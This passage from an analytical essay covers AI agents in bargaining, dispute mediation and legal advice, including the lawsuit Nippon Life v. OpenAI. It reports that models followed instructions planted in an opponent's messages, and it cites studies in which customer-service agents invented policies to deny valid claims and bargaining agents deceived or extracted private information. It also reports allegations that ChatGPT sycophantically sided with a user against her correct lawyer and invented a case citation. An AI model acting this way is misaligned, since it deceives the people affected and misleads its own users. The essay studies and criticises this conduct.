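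Some buyer agents with generous budgets told sellers, when asked, that they could spend 20% more than the list price, and then paid more than the list price. Buyer agents also got smaller discounts as their budgets grew, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest average discounts. Part of that gap is automatic, since an agent whose budget is below the list price can't pay the list price without breaking its instructions. But it may still be wise for a party to give its agent a tight limit at first and loosen it later.

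Text from the other side can also manipulate an agent, because language models can't reliably distinguish their own party's instructions from instructions in an opponent's message. In Liu's tests, models followed such planted instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. This is another reason to put limits in code and to deny the agent access to anything it doesn't need, such as identity documents.

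### Bluffing and misrepresentation

Loyalty to a party does not justify every statement that would help it. The rules for lawyers make a useful distinction. Under the Missouri Supreme Court's *Rule 4-4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (2007), which follows the wording of the American Bar Association's model rule, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. But according to the official comment, negotiators ordinarily don't treat estimates of value, or statements about what settlement a party intends to accept, as statements of material fact.

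The supplier's lawyer can therefore say "my client won't take less than £7,000" when the client would take £3,500. This is a bluff, a false or exaggerated statement about what a party would accept. Saying that an engineer tested the goods and found no fault, when no engineer looked at them, is misrepresentation, a false statement of a fact that matters to the dispute. According to the Resolution Systems Institute's *Formal Opinion 06-439*, a summary of an American Bar Association ethics opinion, the allowance for "posturing" or "puffing" also covers mediation with private sessions. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that state bars have punished lawyers for lying about insurance limits and for settling a case without disclosing that the client had died.

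Silence is harder to classify. A lawyer generally has no duty to tell the other side about unhelpful facts, so the supplier's lawyer needn't volunteer the driver's email about damaged boxes. But a half-truth can count as a false statement. "We have checked our records and the delivery was on time" may be accurate and still be misleading if the customer asked whether anyone had reported damage.

Inventing an alternative offer is also probably more than a bluff. If the customer's agent falsely says that another company has offered to replace the goods for £2,000, it is making up an event, whereas a bluff would misstate what the customer is willing to pay. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models invented alternatives to a deal, and that OpenAI's o4-mini was the worst in this respect. However, it doesn't separate the lies a lawyer could get away with from the rest. *PieArena* (2026) defines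 lying too broadly, covering both inventing a boss's refusal and misstating one's own limit, so an agent could score badly for a bluff that lawyers make every day.

These rules bind lawyers and vary between states. Minnesota's *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* omits the word "material" and bars any knowingly false statement of fact or law, although its comment still allows posturing. Neither rule covers parties without lawyers or their software, but the general law against fraud still applies to the parties. "Knowingly" is the hardest word to apply to an AI agent, because a model may make a false statement by mistake or because its own party gave it false information.

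### When a company's agent knows the customer is right

One experiment dealt with this by first checking what the model knew. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), researchers had 18 models act as a company's customer-service agent in disputes over matters such as tenancy deposits, bills, health-insurance claims and debts. Before each conversation, the model read the policy and the customer's record and answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed. The researchers scored only conversations in which the customer was in the right and the model had said so beforehand.

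The agent then got a private business reason to prefer the company's outcome, but no suggestion that it should lie. On average, the models still made a false statement in 24% to 25% of these conversations. When the company told them to deny the claim and give a false explanation, the figure rose to about 69%.

Models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 almost never lied when they had only an incentive to do so, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 5 lied in under 2% of conversations with only an incentive, but in about 37% when told to lie. GPT-5.5 refused to lie even when told to. A tenant dealing with a landlord's agent usually won't know which model it runs on or what the landlord told it.

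These false claims cross the line set for lawyers because they concern what the customer is legally owed. Outside debt collection, 82% to 96% of the lies involved an invented or misstated policy. Customers can check a policy, and checking made a large difference in the experiment. Among the 11 models that lied most, simulated customers who started with low trust caught 72% of the lies told under incentive alone, compared with 32% for those who started with high trust. Real customers may check more or less than simulated ones.

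Developers can also create a dishonest agent by accident. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a small Qwen model to get the best result for itself in bargaining. It became more deceptive, although they never rewarded deception. An insurer that trained its agent to minimise payouts might likewise end up with one that deceives claimants, even if nobody intended it.

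### Stronger against weaker agents

Even if both agents are honest and follow instructions, one may be better at bargaining. To measure the resulting losses, Zhu and colleagues compared deals in which DeepSeek-R1, one of their strongest models, played both sides with deals in which a weaker model replaced it on one side. The comparison used 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing.

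| Weaker model | As buyer, paid this much more | As seller, received this much less |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

These are percentages of the price, so the percentage effect on a party's gain is larger. If having a weak agent reduced a £5,000 settlement by 14%, the supplier would lose £700, nearly half of the £1,500 it would otherwise gain by settling instead of suing.

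These figures may not apply to disputes, though. The averages are in dollars, so the most expensive properties dominate them. The weaker models are also very old, and a party today would be unlikely to choose GPT-3.5. It is unclear why a weak seller lost so much more than a weak buyer. Buyers always made the first offer and only sellers knew the wholesale cost, which has no obvious equivalent when two companies argue about faulty goods.

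The evidence is mixed on whether better models bargain better. Zhu and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the larger ones got better prices as both buyers and sellers. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found no improvement as the models got better, but this was a weak test because all four were small or mid-sized OpenAI models.

### Whether people noticed a weaker agent

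Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether the people behind the agents could tell. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, and the agents then bargained without consulting them again. In the version of the market whose deals the employees carried out by exchanging the goods in person, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

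Anthropic ran three other versions of the market alongside the real one. In two of the four, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each gap is roughly 12% or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

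Afterwards, people rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced and a score towards either end meant that the deal favoured one side. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .378).

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. This is probably right about individual deals, although an average rating near 4 can also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. The evidence about overall results is weaker. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked the two sets of trades without knowing which was which. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If 61% of people really prefer the Opus results, a study would need about 170 people to have an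 80% chance of detecting that preference. The result from 28 people is compatible both with nobody noticing a difference and with a fair number noticing one.

It is easy to see how a party to a dispute could miss the difference. Suppose the supplier has the stronger agent and the two sides settle the £10,000 claim at £5,900. The customer pays £900 more than at the midpoint of £5,000, but still £600 less than it expected court to cost. The supplier is £2,400 better off than if it had sued. Both may report that they are satisfied, and both would be right to prefer the deal to a trial. The customer never sees the settlement that a better agent would have reached. (The £900 is only an illustration. If the 12% gap in Project Deal held at £5,000, it would be about £600, and nobody has tested whether it does.)

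One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had, a purchase that was within its authority but of little use to him. Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, falsely blamed a delay on moving into a new place. An invented excuse like this is harmless between colleagues, but a supplier's agent that invented a reason for a late delivery could be misrepresenting a material fact.

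### Friendly and forceful agents

Project Deal varied the model, whereas an international competition run mainly by researchers at MIT kept the model the same and varied the instructions. In the competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people wrote instructions for agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations over a rental contract, a job offer or the price of a table or chair. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and for dominance (being assertive and pushing for one's own side).

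Warm agents did better overall because they reached deals more often. When both sides agreed, warm agents earned fewer points in the rental and job negotiations, while dominant agents earned more. Dominant agents also claimed more of the value in completed sales, but their longer conversations were associated with more impasses.

Which style suits a disputant therefore depends on what happens if the talks fail, so the winner of a contest over chairs may not be the best agent for a lawsuit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warm agent would settle the supplier's claim 80% of the time at an average of £4,700, and a forceful one 60% of the time at £5,200. If going to court is worth £3,500 to the supplier, the warm agent is worth £4,460 on average and the forceful one £4,520. If the supplier has to borrow to pay for a trial, so that court is worth only £2,500, the warm agent is worth more,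 at £4,260 compared with £4,120.

Project Deal seems to contradict the result for dominance. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell more items or pay less as buyers, and their sale prices were not significantly higher once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices. But the competition had far more data, and its entrants wrote detailed strategies that they could refine over several rounds, while the employees mostly made a remark or two in a short interview. Vaccaro and colleagues also did not assign the styles at random, so the warm agents in the competition may have won because the people who wrote friendly instructions were better negotiators.

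An earlier version of their paper, based on about 120,000 negotiations, describes the agent with the best combined results. Its instructions made it work through its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed. Another agent, one of those that claimed the most value, tricked its opponents into revealing private information, which MIT Sloan points out would not work the same way on people. Its opponents rated it among the worst to deal with, although they were also AI.

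### Cheap agents against practised opponents

A tenant arguing with a large letting agency usually faces someone who has had the same argument hundreds of times. A cheap AI agent that never gets tired or intimidated could offset some of that advantage. If the tenant would otherwise have dropped an £800 deposit claim, a poor agent that recovers £500 has still helped, even if the letting agency uses a better one.

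The argument is less secure for people who would have negotiated anyway. Suppose the customer would have agreed to pay the supplier £6,300 if it had bargained alone, and a cheap agent gets this down to £5,900. The customer saves £400, even though it pays £900 more than it might have with an agent as good as the supplier's. Unequal access to the best models reduces the benefit here but doesn't remove it. But if the cheap agent reveals the customer's limit, as many of Liu's agents did, the supplier can hold out for £6,500, which is £200 more than the customer would have paid alone.

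The supplier can also respond by buying a better agent. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with their suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026). If every large company does the same, a consumer with a cheap agent could end up about where they started, and a consumer with no agent would be worse off than today. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect the quality of agents to affect demand for them, which is consistent with each side buying better agents to keep up with the other.

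Giving both sides the same model would help but wouldn't make them equal, because agents running on the same model got very different results in the competition. A company with thousands of disputes can also keep refining its agent's instructions, but a tenants' charity could do the same for all its members and publish the instructions. The careful preparation behind the competition's best agent is easy to copy.

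A weaker agent can also be useful for checking the other side's claims. This is mostly a matter of looking things up, and an agent can do it every time at almost no cost. The simulated customers who caught most of the lies did so by reading the policy. A real tenant's agent would have to find the correct rule itself, and would sometimes get it wrong, but it could notice that a rule doesn't exist without being better at bargaining than the landlord's agent.

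None of these experiments compared people who had a cheap agent with people who bargained alone, the comparison the argument depends on. Most concerned sales, where a buyer can shop elsewhere, whereas a supplier and customer in a dispute can resolve it only with each other or in court. Liu's experiments on refunds and medical bills are closer to civil disputes, but the clients were simulated, as were the disputants in Chen and colleagues' study of mediation. The only evidence from real legal claims is the handful of settlements that Mighty reports. A small-claims court or an ombudsman could resolve much of this uncertainty by randomly offering people without lawyers no agent, a cheap one or the best available, and recording what each person finally received, including those who gave up.

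## Legal information, legal advice and unauthorised practice

If a court offered tenants a free negotiating agent, they would soon ask it whether to take the landlord's last offer. A useful answer has to apply the law to the tenant's own case, and in the United States that is generally work for a licensed lawyer. Doing work reserved for lawyers without a licence is called unauthorised practice of law. A federal court in Chicago is now considering whether OpenAI did this through ChatGPT.

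### Where information becomes advice

Legal information states the law in general terms, while legal advice applies the law to one person's case and recommends what to do. Suppose the supplier asks a chatbot about its £10,000 claim, and mentions that the customer complained six weeks after delivery and has now offered £5,000. The four possible replies below run from the most general to the most specific.

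| Reply to the supplier | Information or advice? |
|---|---|
| A business can usually reject faulty goods, but not after keeping them for more than a reasonable time. | Information. Any supplier would get the same answer. |
| Courts look at when the buyer first complained, so suppliers usually collect delivery notes and messages. | Information, although the chatbot chose it because of the supplier's story. |
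| Your customer waited six weeks, so a judge will probably find that it kept the goods too long. | Advice in practice. It applies the law to the supplier's facts. |
| Turn down the £5,000 and sue. Here is your claim, ready to file. | Advice, plus a legal document. |

The chatbot goes beyond legal information when it predicts what the judge will do. For a supplier who reads it the night before a mediation, the prediction has much the same effect as advice to turn down £5,000. On a strict reading of the definition, it isn't quite advice, because it doesn't tell the supplier to do anything.

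Rewording the prediction in general terms doesn't help much. If the chatbot says "a supplier whose customer complained after six weeks would probably win", the supplier still knows the sentence is about its own case. Adding "this is not legal advice" doesn't change what the supplier has learned either.

Deadlines are a harder case. If the supplier asks when its right to sue runs out, the chatbot can add six years, the usual limit for contract claims in England, to the date when payment fell due. This applies the law to the supplier's facts, but it is mostly arithmetic, and it would be silly to make the supplier pay a lawyer for it. (It's less silly if the customer has paid part of the bill, which can restart the six years.)

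A chatbot tends to drift from legal information into legal advice because it builds its answer around the user's facts. A leaflet can't do this by accident, because its text is the same for every reader. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) tries to settle the matter with *Togstad*, a 1980 Minnesota case. Under that decision, a lawyer-client relationship forms when someone seeks and receives legal advice from a lawyer in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it.

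*Togstad* is helpful for thinking about the supplier's prediction, but it concerned a licensed lawyer's duty to a client and doesn't define what people without a licence may do. Applying it also requires already knowing what counts as advice.

### Why evaluative mediation sits close to the line

An evaluative mediator who predicts the judgment and suggests a settlement figure applies the law to the parties' case and recommends a course of action. When asked whether this is legal advice, mediators usually answer that neither party is their client.

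American authorities have disagreed about what mediators may say about the law. Virginia's court system issued guidelines in 1999 that let mediators give legal information but not make specific predictions about how a court would resolve a legal issue. In 2002, the American Bar Association's dispute resolution section took the more permissive view that mediation is not the practice of law, and that a mediator who discusses legal issues with the parties is not giving legal advice.

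The AFCC's standards for family mediators likewise let them give information but not advice. The general Model Standards let mediators give information that their training or experience qualifies them to give, but it isn't obvious what would qualify an AI mediator. A developer could perhaps show that its system is qualified by publishing accuracy figures for one area of law, such as tenancy deposits in one state.

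Licensing aside, these limits make sense because nobody can honestly advise both sides of the same mediation on how much to offer or accept. The customer in the example would pay up to £6,500, so the best advice for the supplier is to hold out for close to that, while the best advice for the customer is to offer little more than £3,500.

But a ban on predictions can favour proposals that come without reasons. An AI mediator that proposes £5,000 without explanation is less likely to break a rule like Virginia's than one that explains that the customer probably complained too late, even though the parties can check only the explanation. A reasonable compromise would be for the AI mediator to give both sides the same general statement of the law, with its source, and ask each how it applies.

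### American licensing and English reserved activities

Each American state writes its own rules on who may practise law, and many define legal practice very broadly. The Illinois Supreme Court's definition, which Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) quotes in its lawsuit against OpenAI, covers court papers, legal instruments and "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law. Read literally, the definition includes informal advice, such as a neighbour's suggestion to sue a landlord.

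A company that offers a legal chatbot nationwide has to deal with dozens of these definitions. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) calls this patchwork a significant barrier to AI tools that could help people with everyday legal problems.

England and Wales take the opposite approach. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities to authorised people: appearing in court for someone, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents (mainly about land), probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. Ordinary legal advice isn't on the list, so a person or a chatbot can tell the supplier that it will probably win, as long as neither is presented as a solicitor.

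In England, the restriction applies later, when someone starts running the court case on the supplier's behalf. Garfield AI does this as a law firm authorised by the Solicitors Regulation Authority in 2025. If a chatbot drafts the claim and the supplier files it itself, all four replies in the table are generally lawful in England, but the prediction and the drafted claim might both be unlawful in Illinois.

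### False statements of law

An answer can be harmful even if it counts as legal information rather than advice. Suppose the chatbot tells the supplier that buyers in England have 30 days to return faulty goods. This general statement counts as information, but it is wrong for this dispute because the 30-day period protects consumers and the customer is a business. A business that has lost the right to return goods can still claim compensation for the fault.

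If one wrong sentence about the law raises the supplier's estimate of its chance of winning from 50% to 85%, the supplier will want at least £7,000 to settle. The customer will pay at most £6,500, so there is no longer a bargaining zone, and neither side knows why the talks failed.

It is hard to say how often this happens. In 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 everyday questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel, and its experts marked the answers. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with 64% for ChatGPT. The scores rate whole answers, so they don't measure how often a tool gets the law wrong. But some of the mistakes would matter in a dispute. Google's Gemini advised withholding money from a builder when a job went wrong, and Which? warned that this could put the customer in breach of contract.

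Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that paid research tools for lawyers from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support it. Some questions deliberately included false premises, which probably raised the rate. But lay users often include false premises by mistake, so a test without any would be too easy.

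These products are all at least a year old, and current models probably make fewer mistakes. But a more accurate model can still mislead the supplier if the supplier never mentions that the customer is a business. To measure this, researchers would need a solicitor to mark real conversations with lay users against the full facts of each dispute.

Courts have documented many errors, but not how often errors occur. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that flagged AI writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers. That figure measures AI use rather than errors, and AI detectors can be unreliable, as the wide range of results in Santa Clara County showed.

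Judges have responded in different ways to litigants who cite invented cases. Pierga reports that a Missouri appeals court imposed a $10,000 penalty on one litigant and a federal court in Michigan fined another $2,900. In January 2026, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states declined to punish a man suspected of citing invented cases, but reminded litigants without lawyers that "Accuracy and honesty matter."

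These cases are a skewed sample, because a fake citation is one of the easiest legal errors to catch. A judge who looks for the case won't find it. But if a chatbot wrongly tells the supplier that its deadline has passed and the supplier gives up, no judge will see the error.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI over help ChatGPT allegedly gave a woman with whom the insurer had already settled. Apart from the earlier court rulings, the following account consists of Nippon's allegations.

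Graciela Dela Torre had disability cover under a policy that Nippon issued to her employer, Nippon Express USA. Nippon approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in August 2019. It stopped paying in November 2021, after deciding she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued in December 2022, and the two sides settled on 2 January 2024. Nippon paid her an undisclosed sum, and she released it from all claims connected with the policy. The court then dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

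A year later, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that errors and missing documents had affected the settlement and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied on 7 January 2025 that there had been no such errors, that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted". Nippon Life Insurance Company of America alleges that ChatGPT concluded she was, and told her that the lawyer's reply invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility.

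If that is accurate, it is a serious example of sycophancy or something close to it, because ChatGPT had the lawyer's letter and the lawyer was right on the main point.

Dela Torre fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement. ChatGPT drafted a motion under Rule 60(b), a federal rule that lets a court reopen a case on limited grounds such as fraud or new evidence. She argued in the motion that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she had learned some of the terms only later. The judge denied the motion on 13 February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

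She had sued two other companies the day before that ruling, and in March she added Nippon to the new case. Nippon counts 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the closed case. It counts 44 motions and similar papers in the new one, along with 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. It alleges that ChatGPT wrote or helped write all of them.

One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina. Nippon found no such decision at that citation. But when someone asked ChatGPT about the case, it produced a summary and the same citation. (The Illinois Supreme Court did decide a real *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, which also concerned an arbitration clause, so ChatGPT may have attached a real name to an invented ruling.)

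One of Nippon's three claims is tortious interference with a contract, which means knowingly and unjustifiably getting someone to break a contract. Nippon says that Dela Torre broke the settlement by trying to reopen the first case and by adding Nippon to the second, and that ChatGPT induced her to do it. The dates weaken this claim because, by Nippon's own account, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement four days before she began asking ChatGPT for legal help. ChatGPT may still have made her more confident and supplied the paperwork.

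Nippon also alleges abuse of process, which means using court procedures for a purpose they weren't designed for. It says Dela Torre filed papers to punish the company and OpenAI helped her through ChatGPT. National Law Review points out that the court can decide this claim without deciding whether a chatbot can practise law. Nippon would still have to connect OpenAI to Dela Torre's alleged purpose, which seems difficult.

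The remaining claim is unlicensed practice of law. Nippon says that ChatGPT gave an Illinois resident legal analysis, research, advice and drafts, although neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI has a licence to practise. This looks like the strongest claim on the facts alleged. Drafting a motion for one person's case is clearly legal practice, if the ban on unlicensed practice applies to software at all.

Nippon wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It has also asked the court to bar OpenAI from giving Dela Torre any more legal help and from practising law in Illinois. If the court granted the wider order and used the state's broad definition of practising law, OpenAI might have to stop ChatGPT from telling anyone in Illinois whether to accept a settlement offer.

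### A tool without intent

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, OpenAI argued that because ChatGPT is not a person, it doesn't have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do it, and that if her arguments were bad, the judge in her case should deal with them. It also pointed out that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

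OpenAI's main argument against the other two claims is that ChatGPT generates text by predicting words, so it can't have the knowledge or intent those claims require. OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that widens access to justice. Kalish thinks the company wants the benefit of two conflicting positions, praising ChatGPT's legal usefulness while calling it a mere word predictor.

These positions don't strictly conflict, since a book of legal forms also widens access to justice without having any intentions. But a book can't read a lawyer's letter and tell the client that the lawyer is manipulating them. It is also hard to accept that software that can draft a Rule 60(b) motion uses no legal skill of "any degree".

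Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which is responsible for its tool. A lawyer quoted by Thomson Reuters similarly says that the AI is not a legal person but the corporation that made it is. Nippon also argues that OpenAI showed intent through the way it trained the model, and that it knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. The monitoring argument seems weak, because scanning chats for abuse with software does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about a disability settlement in Illinois.

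The two sides also disagree about what intent means for software. Nippon cites legal scholars who find that AI agents persist, adapt and strategise in ways that the law associates with intent. It also cites OpenAI's own report on a swarm of its agents that hacked into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal. OpenAI answers that persistence isn't enough and that the AI must have desired the outcome. Even if the agents in the hack had something like intent, that would be little evidence that ChatGPT wanted Dela Torre to break her settlement.

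A ruling may not settle the general question, since OpenAI could win because Nippon chose the wrong statute. Kalish notes that Nippon relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals, although Illinois has a 1917 law that specifically bans corporations from providing legal services. The motion to dismiss was still pending on 9 October 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

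### Regulating the sales pitch, the user or the chatbot

The US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay without using licensing law. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", and the commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a lawyer's. An order that became final in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

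This works well against exaggerated advertising but does little about a general chatbot whose maker insists that it isn't a lawyer, even if people use it as one.

OpenAI's usage policy, as changed on 29 October 2025, allows users to get tailored legal advice only with appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Nippon describes the restriction more broadly, saying that the new version prohibited users from getting tailored legal advice for the first time, and that the delay shows OpenAI's complicity. An OpenAI executive said at the time that the model's behaviour had not changed. A rule about what users may do doesn't make a chatbot refuse, so the supplier could break the policy without noticing.

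A New York bill, S7263, in the version that StateScoop described in early 2026, would prohibit chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unauthorised practice of law, and would let users sue for their losses. The duty would fall on whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not on a developer that only licenses the technology to them (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). OpenAI would be responsible for ChatGPT, and a mediation company would be responsible for a mediator it had built on OpenAI's model. Neither could avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine.

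Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill covers far more than chatbots that impersonate lawyers, and leaves courts to guess what information is lawful. The criticism is fair for that version of the bill. The reply about delivery notes in the table is certainly substantive, and a cautious company would probably block it along with the prediction about the judge.

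The bill has not become law. The Senate amended it in May 2026 and sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). It was still there in late November, according to the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025). Unless both chambers pass it by the end of the year, when the session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The ban on legal answers could face trouble even then, judging by Governor Kathy Hochul's veto of a different bill, which would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be inaccurate. In *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, Campbell (2026) reports that Hochul objected in November to that bill's "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and thought it might violate free-speech protections. A ban restricts speech more than a warning does, although states have long restricted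 legal advice by people.

### States that relax the rules

In September 2025, by contrast, Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel adopted a policy of giving low priority to prosecuting developers of legal-help tools for unauthorised practice. ABA Journal calls the policy the first of its kind. EDRM's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* (2026) reports that the policy has an expiry date, but the office still cited it in September 2026.

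The policy doesn't make the tools legal. The Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *Understanding Practice of Law Issue* (2026) warns that companies providing such services could still be engaged in unauthorised practice, and lists harm to consumers among the factors the office considers before prosecuting. The policy also wouldn't stop a private company from bringing a lawsuit like Nippon's. Other states may still adopt similar policies. IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, and Duke University's Center on Law & Tech have published a *Non-Prosecution Policy Toolkit* (2026) for regulators who want to try this approach.

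Utah's experiment involves more supervision. Since 2020, the state's Supreme Court has run a "sandbox" in which it can approve companies to offer legal services in ways the normal rules forbid, and it has extended the programme to August 2027. The companies report data on harm to consumers, which Colorado's policy alone would not provide. Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms since 2021. This helps technology companies enter the market, but the firms still need lawyers to do the legal work.

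### Should the law prohibit AI legal advice?

The argument for banning unlicensed systems from giving legal advice is that people without legal training can't tell good advice from bad, bad advice is expensive, and licensing screens out most of it.

Dela Torre's case supports the claim that lay users can't judge the quality of legal advice. She had correct advice from a lawyer and, if Nippon is right, rejected it because a chatbot told her to. Jonah Perlin, a law professor whom Pierga interviewed, says AI can produce a legal argument that "looks convincing, even if it is factually wrong".

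But clients can't judge human lawyers very well either, which is why the profession has exams and discipline. Users can check some of what a chatbot tells them, such as whether a case exists, but they can't easily check a prediction about what a judge will do. This is a good reason to make chatbots link to the law they rely on and to be more careful with predictions than with legal rules, but a weaker reason to ban both.

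Errors can cost other people money as well as the user. Nippon says it has spent about $300,000 responding to Dela Torre's filings. It would be unfair to blame ChatGPT for all of that, since people filed hopeless motions long before chatbots existed, but ChatGPT makes such motions much quicker to write.

The access-to-justice reply is that having no advice also harms people. IAALS's *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* says that the vast majority of low- and middle-income Americans can't get affordable legal help when they need it. According to Pierga, half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025 came from people without lawyers, although this count is not limited to the kinds of civil disputes discussed here.

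A chatbot can give some tenants bad advice and still leave tenants better off as a group. In an invented example, 100 tenants each have a good claim to an £800 deposit and can't afford a lawyer. Without help, 20 of them claim and win, recovering £16,000 in total. With a chatbot, 60 claim, but 15 of them, a quarter, lose because of its bad advice and each pay £100 in court fees. The other 45 recover £36,000, so the group gains £34,500 after those fees, more than twice what it would have recovered without the chatbot.

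The result depends on what the tenants would otherwise have done. If a free advice centre would have won the money back for 70 of them, they would have had £56,000, and the chatbot has made them worse off. If the chatbot also encourages 50 tenants with no valid claim to sue, and each claim costs a landlord £300, the landlords lose £15,000, which cancels most of the gain. In the JUSTICE survey, chatbot users were less likely than others to have gone to a solicitor. That could be because chatbots replace solicitors or because people who can't afford a solicitor turn to chatbots, and the survey doesn't show which.

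The claim that licensing screens out errors is the weakest part of the argument as applied to AI. A bar exam is supposed to show that a person knows enough law to advise others. Nippon says that ChatGPT passed one with a score of 297, but also accuses it of inventing a case. Licensed lawyers make serious mistakes too. In *Togstad*, the lawyer told a woman that she had no case and didn't warn her that she had only two years to sue.

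Licensing does more than test knowledge, though. A lawyer has a duty to the client, can lose their livelihood for breaking it and often has insurance to pay for mistakes. A chatbot's user has much less protection. Markovich (2025), who leads a trade association for legal technology, argues in *Scaling Justice* that consumer protection and product liability laws already provide robust safeguards. But DoNotPay's $193,000 payment does little to protect a tenant who has lost a claim. Still, a state could require insurance, testing and a complaints process without requiring a human lawyer to give every answer.

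Thomson Reuters proposes a split along these lines, in which states would still require a licence to represent others in court but would regulate other legal help according to the harm it does to consumers. This resembles the English system but would protect the user more. It wouldn't fully solve Nippon's problem, because Dela Torre represented herself and the harm fell on her opponent. Courts can already deal with that by restricting a litigant who keeps filing hopeless papers, whoever wrote them.

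A strict ban would also block some of the most useful answers. The best reply to Dela Torre would have been that her lawyer was right, that she had signed a release, and that a judge was very unlikely to reopen her case just because she regretted settling. That reply is legal advice because it applies the law to her facts and, in effect, tells her to stop, so a chatbot limited to general information could not have given it.

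## Disclosure, consent and confidentiality

A chatbot can apply the law to a person's case only if the person describes the case, and people in disputes disclose a lot. According to Nippon, Dela Torre uploaded a letter from her own lawyer. A party in a private session with an AI mediator may even type in the lowest sum they would accept. Whether people have really agreed to share this information depends on what they knew beforehand.

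### What a party needs to know

A service could tell a party that it uses AI, what the AI does, who supplies and pays for it, and what happens to the data. Telling the party only that it uses AI is close to useless, because "I use AI tools" is true both of a mediator who runs a spellchecker and of one who lets a chatbot choose the settlement figure.

To give informed consent, a party needs to know any fact that could reasonably change whether they take part, what they reveal or what they accept. The AI's role almost always meets this test. For example, the supplier would weigh a £5,000 proposal differently if it knew that no experienced person had chosen the number. The payer's identity meets the test when the payer has a stake, as a retailer does if it can replace the mediation provider next year. The maker of the underlying model usually matters less, although a customer in a dispute with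 OpenAI would want to know that the mediator ran on an OpenAI model.

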